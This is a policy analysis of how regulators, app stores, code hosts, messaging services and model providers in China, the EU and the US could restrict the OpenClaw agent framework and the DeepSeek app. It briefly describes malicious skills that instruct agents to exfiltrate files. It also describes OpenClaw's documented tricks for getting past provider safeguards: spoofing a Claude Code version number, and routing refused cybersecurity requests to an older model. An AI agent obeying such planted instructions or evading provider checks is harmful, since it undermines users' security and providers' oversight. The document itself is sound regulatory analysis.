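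Companies were just as keen. Gordon describes nearly 1,000 people queuing outside Tencent's headquarters to have its engineers install OpenClaw on their laptops. According to Caixin, Tencent launched a suite of products supporting it on 10 March, the day of CNCERT's alert. On 11 March, as the industry ministry's platform was publishing its dos and don'ts, a state-backed computing platform announced 10 million free tokens (the units in which providers measure and bill model use) for each OpenClaw user. Engineers charged 500 yuan to install the software at a customer's home and also offered to remove it for a fee.

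The two policies are not entirely contradictory, because a local government wants new companies while a security agency wants fewer open servers. A grant could serve both purposes if it paid only for isolated and approved installations, but none of the reported schemes had such a condition. Users could therefore have received a warning that OpenClaw was dangerous and an offer of city funding to use it within the same week.

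The packaged versions have accountable vendors, but they are not necessarily safer. The Chinese cybersecurity company Qihoo 360 released an assistant based on OpenClaw, called 360 Security Claw. OECD's *Chinese AI Security Firm Leaks SSL Private Key in OpenClaw-Based Product* (2026) reports that the installation package contained a private key that the company should have kept secret. OpenClaw's maintainers had nothing to do with this mistake, which could let attackers intercept and manipulate users' communications.

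### Use after the warnings

Adoption seems to have continued. On 12 March, a day after Bloomberg reported on the notices, the AI company SenseTime announced that it had integrated its office assistant with OpenClaw. On 20 March, *OpenClaw Craze Fuels Fresh AI Ambitions, Fears in China* (Liu, Qu and Ding, 2026) described companies rushing to put the agent into apps, devices and cloud services.

The most useful evidence comes from a guide by the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA). GMT8 Press's *"OpenClaw Class Intelligent Agent Deployment Risk Management Guide" officially released* (2026) dates it to 10 April. AIIA (2026) says OpenClaw was moving from enthusiasm among open-source developers to larger trials. Organisations in finance, manufacturing and government were testing it in private installations isolated on internal networks, with as few permissions as possible.

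If this is accurate, the notices did not keep OpenClaw out of banks and government offices for long. They may instead have led organisations to replace unapproved copies with approved ones, a better result than a complete ban. But the guide gives no number of installations, and one of its main authors was Tencent's cloud business, which sells hosting for OpenClaw. The guide also doesn't show whether the warnings led to the precautions or whether large organisations would have isolated the software anyway. Repeating the count of exposed instances on Alibaba Cloud with the same method would provide better evidence about the hosts.

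### From OpenClaw to agents in general

On 31 March, the standards committee TC260 opened a consultation on security guidelines for "OpenClaw-type" agents. Digital Policy Alert's *Cybersecurity standard practice guidelines for deployment and use of openclaw-type intelligent agents* (2026) records that it closed about two weeks later, on 15 April. The term "OpenClaw-type" would have covered forks, if an organisation could tell which agents counted as the same type.

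TC260 published the final version of the guidelines on 1 July. *TC260 Released Cybersecurity Standard Practice Guideline*, a notice from the American technology trade group USITO, gives the new title, which refers to intelligent agents and no longer to OpenClaw. The change avoids arguments about whether a rewritten fork still resembles the original. Hong Kong's privacy commissioner drew on these mainland guidelines in August.

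According to MLex's *China issues new guidelines on deployment, use of AI agents* (2026), TC260's guidelines say an organisation should assess an agent's security before using it, harden the system before deployment, control permissions strictly throughout its use, and securely erase all data at the end. Erasure is easy to forget with OpenClaw, which keeps memory and credentials on the machine where it runs. TC260 wrote the guidelines for deployers, who can follow them regardless of who wrote the code. MLex calls the steps requirements, but the document is a practice guideline, and USITO describes it as support for people who want to use agents securely and in line with existing law.

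At the end of July, the committee also published draft security practices for companies that provide AI browsers, agent services and the tools that agents use, according to USITO (2026). These companies are easier to find than the author of an anonymous skill, although a skill author can also be a tool provider in the ordinary sense.

### The Implementation Opinions of 8 May

Between the draft and the final guidelines, China's internet regulator, its industry ministry and the National Development and Reform Commission, which plans the economy, issued a broader policy, the Implementation Opinions on agents. The policy defines agents as intelligent systems "capable of autonomous perception, memory, decision-making, interaction, and execution", according to the full English translation in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*. A running copy of OpenClaw connected to a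 model meets this definition, but OpenClaw's code alone does not, because it contains no model.

The Opinions sort an agent's decisions into three levels:

- decisions that only the user may make
- decisions that the agent may make with the user's authorisation
- decisions that the agent may make by itself

Users keep the right to know about the agent's autonomous actions and have the final say over them, and the agent must stay within the authority it has received. For the user who asks OpenClaw to move a meeting, searching the calendar could belong to the third level, writing to the accountant to the second, and signing a contract with the accountant to the first. The drafters did not assign particular actions to levels, and which agents comply will depend on how someone eventually does. OpenClaw runs commands on a computer without a prompt by default, so it would not comply if each command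 required authorisation, but almost any agent would comply if one general permission at installation were enough.

Duties also depend on the setting. In sensitive sectors and key industries, regulators are to decide where organisations may use agents and apply measures such as filing, testing and product recalls. For everyday entertainment and office work, the Opinions rely on self-assessment, reporting, rules set by platforms and industry self-regulation. Most private uses of OpenClaw would fall into this everyday category.

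The text assigns tasks to several kinds of businesses, including development platforms, distribution platforms and service providers, which should write fair rules and make responsibilities clear. It does not give volunteer maintainers a comparable list. Instead, the three bodies want Chinese open-source communities to pay more attention to agents, and encourage companies and universities to contribute to open-source agent frameworks. Whoever supplied a hospital with a packaged agent would therefore most likely have to carry out any recall. If the hospital had downloaded the free code itself, it would be the only party left to do so.

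### Whether any of this binds

The official text of the Opinions contains no penalties and no date on which they became enforceable, although some secondary accounts give 15 July 2026. It provides for filing, testing and recalls "in accordance with laws, regulations, regulatory requirements, and security standards", so an authority would need another legal basis to punish anyone.

The date belongs to separate rules on humanlike AI services, according to Chen's *Are we human?* (2026). China Money Network's *China’s New AI Regulations Prompt Doubao and Qwen Shutdowns* (2026) says these rules cover services that imitate human traits for sustained emotional interaction and exclude workplace assistants. The two policies are easy to confuse because the chatbot apps Doubao and Qwen responded to the humanlike rules by switching off features that they called agents, and Zhao's *China's new AI rules*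 discusses both policies together as developments of July 2026.

The Opinions can still affect behaviour without penalties. Wang Xinrui, a lawyer at Shihui Partners whose comments appear in *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents*, sees them as a supporting policy document for governments, public institutions, state-owned companies and large platforms, with legislation to follow. These organisations have strong reasons to follow central policy even when no court would enforce it, but a private user with a copy of the software on a home computer could ignore the Opinions altogether. Central policy also favours wider use of agents. The official Q&A, which Geopolitechs also translated, cites a national target of over 70% adoption of agents and smart devices by 2027.

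On 27 June, China's standards administration ordered a mandatory national standard on the security of agent applications (国家标准委, 2026). The internet regulator is in charge, and the drafters include CNCERT and the telecoms company China Mobile. They have 18 months, which would take them to the end of 2027. Under China's Standardisation Law, nobody may produce, sell, import or provide products or services that fail a mandatory standard. This should cover a cloud host that sells OpenClaw as a service. It is much less certain that publishing free code on a foreign website counts as providing a product, and even if it does, Chinese authorities would have trouble enforcing the law against people who live outside China.

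## App stores, code hosts and messaging services: from DeepSeek to agent software

European authorities had the reverse problem in 2025, when they could identify a vendor but not easily hold it to account. DeepSeek, a chatbot from a Chinese company with no office in the EU, became one of the most downloaded apps in several countries. The company could afford a fine, but it could ignore a letter from Italian or German regulators without much risk. Apple and Google, which distribute the app, are much easier to reach.

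DeepSeek's app sends what users type to servers in China. The company also publishes open-weight models, which people can run on their own machines without sending DeepSeek any data. Most measures against DeepSeek applied to the app and the service behind it, not to the published models.

### Italy and South Korea, early 2025

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, wrote to the two companies behind DeepSeek on 28 January 2025, after a complaint from the consumer organisation Altroconsumo. The Garante gave them 20 days to explain what personal data they collected, on what legal basis, and where they kept it. On 29 January the app disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores. The Garante's head, Pasquale Stanzione, told ANSA (2025) that he did not know whether his office had caused the disappearance.

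The companies quickly replied that they had removed the app themselves, did not operate in Italy and were not subject to the GDPR, according to D'Ottavio's *The Garante imposes a definitive limitation on the processing of Italian users’*. The Garante found this answer wholly inadequate. Its press release of 30 January, *Intelligenza artificiale* (2025), announced an urgent order to stop processing Italian users' data with immediate effect.

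That order bound only the two companies. On the day the Garante issued it, people in Italy could still open DeepSeek's website, although the company was restricting new registrations because of attacks on its service. As D'Ottavio explains, the Garante treated the website's availability as proof that DeepSeek offered a service to Italians, and concluded that the GDPR applied, including the duty to appoint a representative in the EU. This is a reasonable reading of the law, but the Garante still had no one in Italy to enforce the order against.

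Associated Press' *South Korea pauses downloads of DeepSeek's AI apps due to privacy concerns* (2025) reports that the apps left the Korean stores on the evening of 15 February, and that DeepSeek had agreed to work with the country's Personal Information Protection Commission before bringing them back. The suspension stopped only new downloads. DeepSeek already had about 1.2 million smartphone users in the country in late January, by one analyst's estimate, and they could keep using the apps. The website also stayed open, according to ThaiCERT's *South Korea Temporarily Suspends DeepSeek App Downloads Over Data Protection Concerns* (2025). The commission could only advise existing users to delete the app or keep personal information out of it.

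The commission then inspected the service and found that DeepSeek had sent data abroad without users' consent, and that the text users typed had gone to Volcano, a subsidiary of TikTok's owner ByteDance. The app returned on 28 April. By then DeepSeek had published a privacy policy in Korean, named four foreign recipients of user data, and given users a way to keep their text out of AI training. Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months* describes this as partial acceptance of the commission's recommendations. The commission had also told DeepSeek to delete the text already sent to Volcano, but an official said the commission could not yet confirm whether the text had been deleted.

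The Korean result depended on DeepSeek wanting to return to the app stores. A company that denies being subject to the law, as DeepSeek did in Italy, has not started to negotiate. A regulator would have less leverage over the OpenClaw foundation, which sells nothing.

### Berlin's notice to Apple and Google

Berlin's data protection commissioner, Meike Kamp, began by asking DeepSeek itself, on 6 May 2025, to withdraw its apps from the German stores, stop sending personal data to China, or meet the legal conditions for those transfers. DeepSeek did not comply.

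On 27 June Kamp notified Apple and Google that the DeepSeek app was illegal content, and explained why in a press release (Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection, 2025). The GDPR allows personal data to leave the EU only if the EU has formally recognised the destination country's data protection as adequate or the sender has added safeguards that make it so. The EU has not recognised China's, and DeepSeek had not convinced the commissioner that its own safeguards were equivalent, since Chinese authorities have extensive access to data held by Chinese companies and users have no effective remedy in China.

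The stores did not remove the app. Pulse Z's *Berlin pushes back* reports that Google said in August that it did not intend to, and that Apple had not answered. By the end of the year both had refused, according to the Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection's annual report, *Jahresbericht der Berliner Beauftragten für Datenschutz und Informationsfreiheit*. The commissioner planned to complain through the stores' internal procedures and, if that failed, possibly to take the dispute to an outside settlement body. The report nevertheless calls the notice a pragmatic approach to serious violations. The notice took little effort to send, but Germans could still download the app half a year later.

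### A notice and an order

The commissioner had used Article 16 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU law on the duties of online intermediaries. Article 16 lets anyone notify a host of content they consider illegal. The sender must explain why it is illegal, say exactly where it is, and declare that the notice is made in good faith. The host must decide in a "timely, diligent, non-arbitrary and objective manner" and tell the sender what it decided (Council of the European Union, 2022). The host does not have to agree with the sender, even if the sender is a public authority.

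A notice has force because a host is not liable for illegal content it does not know about, but can lose this protection if it learns of the content and leaves it up. Under Article 16, a notice counts as knowledge only if a diligent host could recognise the illegality without a detailed legal examination. A notice about an app that imitates a bank's login page to collect passwords would easily meet this test. But deciding whether Chinese law protects a German user's chat history as well as European law does requires detailed legal analysis. Apple and Google could therefore refuse without taking on much legal risk, which may be one reason they did.

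At least one specialist, the law professor Theodore Christakis, thinks the commissioner had the law wrong. Cross-Border Data Forum's *From Transfers to Takedowns* summarises his argument that no "transfer" takes place, in the GDPR's sense, when a foreign company collects data directly from people in the EU. European regulators' own guidelines support this. But in the annual report the commissioner also objects to DeepSeek passing the data on to Chinese contractors, which can be a transfer when the company passing it on is itself subject to the GDPR. Christakis's argument is probably weaker against that complaint. Still, it helps Apple and Google that the point needs so much explaining.

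Christakis also objects to the use of a notice because it leaves two private companies to judge a difficult question of data protection law. He would prefer an order under Article 9 of the DSA, which only a court or an authority can issue. Under the article, as reproduced in Prighter's *Liability of Providers of Intermediary Services*, the order must cite its legal basis, explain which provision the content breaks, identify the content precisely, and tell the host and the uploader how they can challenge the decision. It may cover no more territory than strictly necessary. The host must report whether and when it acted.

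An authority's power to issue orders under Article 9 of the DSA has to come from another EU or national law. Recital 25, quoted in Hannes Snellman's *Liability of providers of intermediary services*, confirms that courts and authorities may order a host to remove illegal content even when the host is not liable for it. The GDPR's corrective powers are aimed at those who process personal data or decide how others process it. An app store that only offers DeepSeek for download may do neither with users' chats. If so, the commissioner would have needed a basis in other law to order Apple to do anything about the chats.

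Christakis suggests ordinary GDPR enforcement for companies that have an EU presence or cooperate, and an Article 9 order as a last resort against companies that do neither. DeepSeek fits the latter group well. His proposal would give the company and the stores a decision they could challenge in court, but it only works in countries where the law gives an authority power over the store.

Berlin's remaining options are weaker. Large platforms must give a sender who is unhappy with their decision six months to complain free of charge, and qualified staff must supervise the answer rather than leave it to an automatic reply. The sender can then go to a certified dispute settlement body, which normally decides within 90 days. If the sender wins, the platform pays the body's fees. The platform does not have to follow the body's decision, and either side can still go to court.

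### The American order of October 2026

The United States used its power as a customer to restrict DeepSeek. Stan (2026), in *US orders civilian federal agencies to remove DeepSeek from their systems*, reports that the Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products and stop buying them. The order also bars DeepSeek from federal contracts. It is based on a 2018 law on the security of government supply chains and dated 24 July 2026, but the department made it public only on 19 October. The department cited the risk that user data could reach the Chinese government and the possibility that the models conceal malware or security flaws.

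Unlike the measures against the app, the order also covers other companies' tools built on DeepSeek's models. Otherwise, an agency could have bought the same model under an American brand. The order goes further than the concern about data requires, since a model running on an agency's own servers need not send anything to China, but the worry about hidden flaws would still apply to such a model.

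An agency that runs OpenClaw with a DeepSeek model could comply by switching to a different model and keeping OpenClaw. Like the Chinese and Hong Kong notices to public bodies, the order does not cover private use, and DeepSeek remained available to everyone else.

### What an app store could do about OpenClaw

App stores matter much less for OpenClaw than for DeepSeek. People usually install OpenClaw with a command that downloads the code from the project's website or a public package registry. A store could remove OpenClaw's companion apps for phones and computers, but users would still have the agent and could still message it through Telegram.

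The legal argument would also be harder. The commissioner considered DeepSeek's app illegal because of what the company did with people's data. OpenClaw's maintainers do not ordinarily receive a user's files or messages, and the deployer decides where these go. An authority would have to argue that the code is illegal because some deployers break the law with it, and that argument would apply equally to any email program.

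Companies that sell hosted versions do handle their customers' data. If one were based outside the EU and refused to cooperate, an authority could report its app to an app store, much as Berlin's did with DeepSeek.

### Code hosts and the youtube-dl affair

Code hosts look more promising. The main copy of OpenClaw's code is on GitHub, which Microsoft owns, and most contributors and many users get it there. The project also relies on infrastructure from GitHub, Cloudflare, Vercel and Convex, according to the announcement of its foundation. An authority could easily find a lawyer for each of these companies.

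GitHub has already had to remove a popular open-source program, youtube-dl, which downloads videos from YouTube and other sites. On 23 October 2020 the Recording Industry Association of America, which represents record companies, sent GitHub a notice arguing that the tool bypassed a technical protection on YouTube's videos, which American copyright law forbids. The association pointed to tests in the code that used songs by well-known artists, but did not claim that the code copied anyone's music. GitHub took down the project and more than a dozen forks.

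Users immediately uploaded new copies to GitHub and elsewhere. One used a quirk of the site to make the code appear in the repository where GitHub publishes takedown notices. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, then wrote to GitHub on the developers' behalf, arguing that youtube-dl did not decrypt anything and worked much as a web browser does. GitHub restored the project on 16 November. By then the developers had removed the references to the songs. GitHub promised to have lawyers and technical experts review similar claims, to leave code up where a claim was ambiguous, and to put $1 million into a fund to defend developers.

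The removal lasted just over three weeks, and the program remained easy to get, but developers temporarily lost the place where they reported bugs and agreed on fixes. For youtube-dl this was mainly a nuisance, because when the program breaks, it only fails to download videos. OpenClaw, by contrast, can run commands on its user's machine and needs frequent fixes. If GitHub removed the main copy, existing installations would keep working but might stop receiving security fixes, and new users would have to choose among copies posted by strangers, some of which would probably contain malware.

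Those who want software removed can also target another intermediary. In 2023 three record companies won a case in a Hamburg court against Uberspace, a small German company that hosted youtube-dl's website but not its code. A small host may find it cheaper to drop a customer than to fight such a case, whereas GitHub could pay for experts and a defence fund. Even GitHub does not always resist, and in 2022 it removed the Tornado Cash code after American sanctions.

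A code host can help without removing the main project. It can show a warning on a version with a known vulnerability, pass security reports to maintainers, or take down a fork that somebody has added malware to. None of this requires a finding that OpenClaw itself is illegal.

### Malicious skills on ClawHub

ClawHub, the registry for OpenClaw's skills, is a better target. At the beginning of February 2026, the security company Koi checked all of the roughly 2,800 skills then on it and found that about 340 (about 12%) were malicious, according to *SANS Stormcast Tuesday, February 3rd, 2026* (Ullrich, 2026). Around 320 of these belonged to a single campaign that installed infostealers, programs that collect passwords and other secrets from a computer.

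Koi examined the whole registry, so its results don't come from a selection of the worst skills. But it counted skills rather than installations. A few harmless skills may account for most use, and attackers can easily publish hundreds of near-identical malicious ones. More than nine in ten of the malicious skills came from one campaign, so the registry's operator could have removed them by recognising a single pattern. As Ullrich observed, the registry was also still small enough to audit in full.

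The security company Snyk found a lower figure when it scanned 3,984 skills from ClawHub and a second registry in the same week. It confirmed by hand that 76 of them, about 2%, carried malicious payloads. It also found at least one critical security problem in 13% of the skills, but many of these were careless mistakes, such as a password left in the code. The two companies covered different registries and used different tests for malice, so the lower figure is weak evidence that ClawHub was improving.

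The maintainers responded within days. ClawHub hides a skill after several users report it. Since 7 February it has also sent new skills to VirusTotal, Google's malware scanning service. It blocks those that VirusTotal finds malicious, shows a warning on suspicious ones, and rescans published skills daily. This should catch known infostealers, but it is less reliable against a skill that contains no harmful program, only a sentence in plain English telling the agent to send a file to a certain address. According to the foundation's announcement, the Chinese company Tencent has assigned full-time maintainers whose work includes ClawHub.

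Blocking a skill does not remove it from machines that already have it, just as Korean users who had installed DeepSeek kept it on their phones. Skills are also folders of text and code that anyone can publish on a website or send to a friend. But most people find strangers' skills through the registry's search page, so an attacker whose skill is removed from that page loses most of the audience. Lawful users lose very little when ClawHub removes a skill that steals passwords, but authors of honest skills may suffer if a scanner flags their work by mistake.

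### Whether ClawHub has duties under the DSA

ClawHub stores what skill authors upload and shows it to the public, so it is a hosting service under the DSA and, more specifically, an online platform. Its non-profit status is unlikely to exempt it, because the European Commission has designated Wikipedia, whose operator is also a non-profit foundation, as a very large online platform.

It is somewhat unclear who provides ClawHub. The OpenClaw foundation, an American non-profit, describes ClawHub as part of its ecosystem, which suggests that the foundation runs it, though contributors and sponsors do some of the work. A host based outside the EU that offers its service there must designate a contact point for authorities and appoint a legal representative in the EU. Eduverse's *Due-diligence duties for all intermediaries and hosting services* lists both among the duties that apply even to hosts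 that are not online platforms. The representative would help authorities considerably by giving them an address in the EU to write to.

The host must also give anyone an easy way to report illegal content, according to *Obligations for provider of hosting services*, a summary by Bulgaria's Communications Regulation Commission. The host must deal with each notice diligently and give the uploader reasons if it removes something. ClawHub's report button already does part of this.

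Micro and small enterprises are exempt from the heavier duties on online platforms, such as running an internal complaints system and giving priority to notices from officially recognised experts. The EU's limits for a small enterprise are 50 staff and €10 million in turnover or balance sheet. The foundation's announcement named ten full-time staff, so it probably qualifies unless donations put it over the financial limit.

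A notice about a malicious skill would be much stronger than Berlin's notice about DeepSeek. Stealing passwords is a crime everywhere in the EU, and a competent host can see from the code what the skill does, so no detailed legal examination is necessary. If ClawHub ignored such a notice, it would risk liability for the damage. An authority could therefore achieve more by forwarding Koi's list than by trying to have the whole framework declared illegal. A skill that is merely badly written would be harder to act against, because careless code isn't in itself illegal content.

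### WhatsApp's terms and the competition cases

Many people give their OpenClaw agent its orders through a messaging service, which could refuse to carry them.

Meta, which owns WhatsApp, has done something similar for its own reasons. In October 2025 it changed the terms of WhatsApp's business interface, which companies use to message their customers. From 15 January 2026, AI providers could no longer use the interface if an AI assistant was the main thing they offered. An airline could still have a chatbot that answered questions about luggage, but OpenAI could not offer ChatGPT there. Meta said general-purpose chatbots burdened a system built for something else, but it kept its own assistant, Meta AI, in the app.

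Competition authorities objected to the new terms. Italy's, which was already investigating how Meta had built Meta AI into WhatsApp, widened its case in November and in December ordered Meta to suspend the terms while the investigation continued. The European Commission opened a case covering the rest of the European Economic Area on 4 December, and in February 2026 told Meta that it intended to impose interim measures too. In March Meta offered to let rival chatbots use the interface in Europe for twelve months, for a fee. These steps were provisional and did not settle whether Meta had broken competition law.

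The terms hardly apply to a self-hosted OpenClaw, because it doesn't usually connect to WhatsApp through the business interface. The user links the agent to an ordinary account by scanning a code, as they would to link a laptop, and WhatsApp treats it as another of the user's devices. A company that offered OpenClaw to the public through a business number would be much more likely to fall under the terms.

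WhatsApp's ordinary terms forbid unauthorised automated use, and Meta can close accounts that break them. This would be a harsh penalty for users, because the agent may share the account they use to message their family. Users could also easily avoid it by moving the agent to Telegram, which has an official interface for bots, or to a web page on their own machine.

The competition cases make it harder for a security regulator to enlist messaging services. If a regulator asked Meta to keep outside agents off WhatsApp, it would be asking for conduct close to what the Italian authority had ordered Meta to suspend. Meta would also have a commercial reason to agree. A narrower request, such as blocking accounts that send malicious instructions to other people's agents, would create less conflict.

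### Pressure without a court

When an intermediary agrees to an authority's request to remove something, no judge has to consider whether the request was lawful. For example, on 2 October 2025 the Department of Justice asked Apple to remove ICEBlock, an app that let people in the United States report sightings of immigration officers. Apple removed it the same day, telling the developer that information from law enforcement had shown a risk to officers. The developer, Joshua Aaron, denied this and sued federal officials in December, arguing that they had coerced Apple into suppressing protected speech.

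American law limits such requests. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously held that officials may try to persuade private companies but may not coerce them into punishing speech on the government's behalf. A developer has to show that officials coerced the company, in a conversation the developer wasn't part of, while the company maintains that it applied its own rules. Aaron found lawyers to take this on, but a volunteer who maintains a small fork might give up.

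Berlin's notice shows that a request can be more open than this. The commissioner published its reasons, informed Germany's DSA regulator, and named the provision that DeepSeek had allegedly broken. If the stores had removed the app, they would have had to give DeepSeek a statement of reasons, and DeepSeek could have complained and gone to a settlement body or a court. Uncomfortably, Apple refused this detailed public notice but granted the Department of Justice's request within a day. Two cases prove little, but they fit the suspicion that an intermediary considers who is asking as well as the argument.

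The DSA's safeguards may also be less secure than they appear. In December 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in *Russmedia* that an online marketplace was responsible under the GDPR for personal data in a user's advertisement. Keller argues in Tech Policy Press' *In Russmedia Ruling, the GDPR Displaces Europe's Rules for Online Speech* that people who object to a post can now present their complaint as a data protection claim, and that the platform might then have to remove the post without telling its author or allowing an appeal. This danger is greater for social media than for ClawHub, because most skills contain no personal data.

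For a skill author, the more practical limit is the registry's size. As long as the foundation counts as a small enterprise, the DSA requires it to explain a removal to the author if it has the author's contact details, but does not require it to hear a complaint. If a scanner mistook a harmless calendar skill for malware, the programmer would have to rely on the maintainers' goodwill or sue an American non-profit over free software.

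## Model providers: cutting off the model an agent runs on

An OpenClaw agent calls a language model at every step of a task, and the model usually runs on a company's servers. The company can stop the agent by refusing its requests, without finding the agent's machine or the people who wrote its code. Google and Anthropic restricted OpenClaw in early 2026. They gave commercial and technical reasons, and no authority appears to have asked them to.

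Both companies sell access to their models in two ways. A subscriber pays a flat monthly fee, mainly to use the company's own apps, while an API customer pays for every token. The flat fee suits people typing questions, who might send dozens or perhaps hundreds a day, according to Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026). A coding agent can generate thousands of requests. Many OpenClaw users had connected their agent to a subscription, so they paid a flat fee for work that would have cost much more through the API.

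### Google's suspensions in February

Around 12 February, people who had linked OpenClaw to Antigravity, Google's coding tool, began getting locked out. Some were paying $250 a month. PiunikaWeb (2026), a technology news site, reports that users received no warning email or grace period and saw no obvious way to appeal.

Varun Mohan, who runs Antigravity, said a sudden jump in use had made the service worse for everyone else, so Google had blocked accounts that sent most of their traffic, in many cases over 90%, from outside Antigravity. Mohan said these users had lost access only to Antigravity, but PiunikaWeb reports that some publicly claimed Google had disabled their whole accounts.

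Some users whom Google banned say they had not knowingly broken its rules. In *Account Restricted Without WARNING*, a thread on Google's developer forum, one user wrote that OpenClaw had silently fallen back on the Antigravity login and that they noticed only afterwards. Another blamed their ban on an editor extension that tracked their remaining quota. Nobody has checked these claims, but such mistakes are likely when a company selects accounts by their traffic and doesn't ask the users first.

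On 27 February Google announced that it was restoring everyone's access. But it kept the rule, and its FAQ now named OpenClaw, OpenCode and Anthropic's Claude Code as prohibited tools. Anyone who wanted to use an outside agent with Google's models could still buy an API key. Steinberger said he would remove support for Antigravity from OpenClaw, which would help Google enforce its rule.

### Anthropic's changes of course

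On 4 April, Anthropic stopped letting Pro and Max subscribers use their plan allowance with OpenClaw, and said it would do the same for other outside agent frameworks. In an email quoted in TechRadar's *Bad news Claude users* (2026), the company wrote that these tools put "an outsized strain on our systems". Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, said Anthropic had not built its subscriptions for such use and was giving priority to customers of its own products and its API, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic cuts Claude subscribers off from OpenClaw in cost crackdown* (2026).

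Subscribers could keep using Claude with OpenClaw by paying for extra usage on top of their plan or by switching to an API key at the normal rates. For the mid-range model Sonnet 4.6, those rates were $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. To soften the change, Anthropic offered a one-time credit worth a month's subscription and discounts of up to 30% on usage bought in advance. Steinberger and the investor Dave Morin tried to negotiate but said they only managed to delay the change by a week.

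The Next Web puts the cost of running one agent for a full day at $1,000 to $5,000 at API prices, which is very unlikely to be typical. Forrester's *OpenClaw Is Dead* reports that the agent would cost its author, a self-described demanding user, $25 to $50 a day. That is still $750 to $1,500 a month, compared with $200 for a Max subscription.

The restriction soon loosened. On 21 April ClawdBytes (2026) reported that Anthropic's staff had told the OpenClaw project that subscribers could again run it through Claude Code's command-line program. In May Anthropic announced that outside agents would have a separate monthly credit from 15 June. The credit would be $20 for Pro and $100 or $200 for Max, according to Zed, whose code editor the plan affected. Unused credit would expire at the end of the month, according to VentureBeat. But on 15 June Anthropic paused the plan. Anthropic's *Use the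 Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* confirms that outside apps still draw on the ordinary subscription limits, and that in October the company added monthly API credits to some plans.

Whether Anthropic permits an agent to use Claude through a user's subscription now depends on how the agent connects. Anthropic's terms for Claude Code forbid outside developers from offering a Claude login in their own apps or sending requests through their users' subscriptions, but a user may sign in to an unmodified copy of Claude Code. OpenClaw has adapted to this and can start the user's own copy of Claude Code and leave the login to that program, according to *Anthropic*, its documentation page on Claude. Anthropic also reserves the right to enforce its restrictions without notice, so users cannot count on this arrangement lasting.

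### OpenAI's support and the users who switched

OpenAI took the opposite approach with its coding agent, Codex. On the day of Anthropic's April announcement, OpenAI employee Thibault Sottiaux publicly endorsed using Codex subscriptions with outside agents, according to the blog Virtual Uncle. In May, while Anthropic's customers were complaining about the planned credits, Sam Altman offered new business customers two free months of Codex.

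According to OpenClaw's announcement of the foundation, OpenAI donates to it, supports the project's use of models, and has set up Claw Labs, an internal team under Steinberger that works on improving both the project and the models. OpenAI therefore stands to gain when a competitor restricts OpenClaw, and it would have more to lose than Anthropic did if an authority asked it to impose similar limits.

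It is unclear how many users switched. Axios describes critical replies to a post by one of Anthropic's product managers, including some from people who said they were moving to Codex, but they may not all have done so. Switching is easy. OpenClaw's documentation lists subscription-style plans from OpenAI and from the Chinese services Qwen Cloud, MiniMax and Z.AI as alternatives to Claude. A user who has an account with one of them can change the model with a single command, and the agent's files and skills stay where they are.

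### What a provider can see and do

A provider knows which account a request comes from and usually how the customer pays. It can see how many requests arrive and when. It also receives all the text that OpenClaw assembles for the model. In the example of the accountant meeting, the provider would receive the calendar entry, the model's request to change it, and OpenClaw's report that the change had worked.

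But the provider depends on OpenClaw for all of this. It cannot check whether a command really ran, whether a person approved it first, or whether the agent was working in a sandbox. It cannot see what the agent does with another company's model. If a stranger takes over the agent, its requests still come from the owner's account.

A provider cannot fully rely on what a program reports about itself. Anthropic uses the version number of Claude Code to decide which programs may use its newer models. With one type of login, OpenClaw includes a Claude Code version number in its direct requests. If Anthropic rejects the number as too old, OpenClaw retries with the version named in the rejection. OpenClaw's documentation openly describes this as a way to use new models without updating OpenClaw, but another developer could use the same method to disguise its program.

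Traffic patterns are harder to disguise, which may be why Google relied on them. An agent that checks a mailbox every ten minutes through the night doesn't look like a person using a coding tool. But many harmless automated jobs produce similar traffic, so the pattern alone doesn't show that anything is wrong.

Customers who buy Claude through Amazon's or Google's cloud may have their account with the cloud company, in which case Anthropic may know little about them. Anthropic also offers some organisations zero data retention, under which it does not normally keep their prompts and answers, so an investigator who came a week later would have much less to read.

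A provider can take milder steps than suspending an account, such as limiting requests per minute, raising the price, or refusing particular kinds of work. According to OpenClaw's documentation, when Anthropic's Sonnet 5.5 declines certain requests, including some about cybersecurity, an older model can answer them instead. Refusing one kind of work leaves the user's agent running for other tasks. It also works on forks, because the provider judges the request and does not need to recognise the software that sent it.

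High API prices would be a less stable tool for an authority trying to discourage careless use, because competition between providers would gradually lower them. By November 2026, Sonnet 5.5 cost $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, a third less than Sonnet 4.6 had cost in April.

### Duties on model providers under the AI Act

So far the providers had acted on their own initiative, but in the EU an authority can now demand more of them than of anyone else in OpenClaw's supply chain. The AI Act places duties on companies that supply general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), all these companies must document certain information about their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data.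 Providers of the most advanced models must also address systemic risks, including cyberattacks and loss of control over the model.

The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes three powers that it can use in sequence:

- It can demand documents and information from a provider.
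- It can evaluate a model, with outside experts and access to the model itself, if the information is insufficient or independent experts raise an alert.
- It can require a provider to meet its obligations or reduce a serious risk and, in the extreme case, to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, without first proving that a model is dangerous. Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, told The Next Web that a provider can be fined merely for refusing a request for information or giving misleading answers. Providers from outside the EU must appoint a representative there, so the Commission should not have the difficulty that Italy's data protection authority had with DeepSeek.

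These powers fit OpenClaw only loosely because they concern the model, not the people who use it. The AI Office could reasonably ask a provider how it detects agents that an attacker has taken over, and require improvements if the weakness amounted to a systemic risk. It probably could not make a provider drop OpenClaw merely because some deployers had set it up carelessly. The AI Office also would not normally supervise the combination of OpenClaw and a model. It supervises AI systems where one company supplies both the model and the system, or where the system is part of a very large online platform. National authorities supervise most other systems.

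According to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's newsletter, older models generally have until August 2027 to comply. The office is also short of people. Pisonero Hernández reported for Agence Europe that only 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety.

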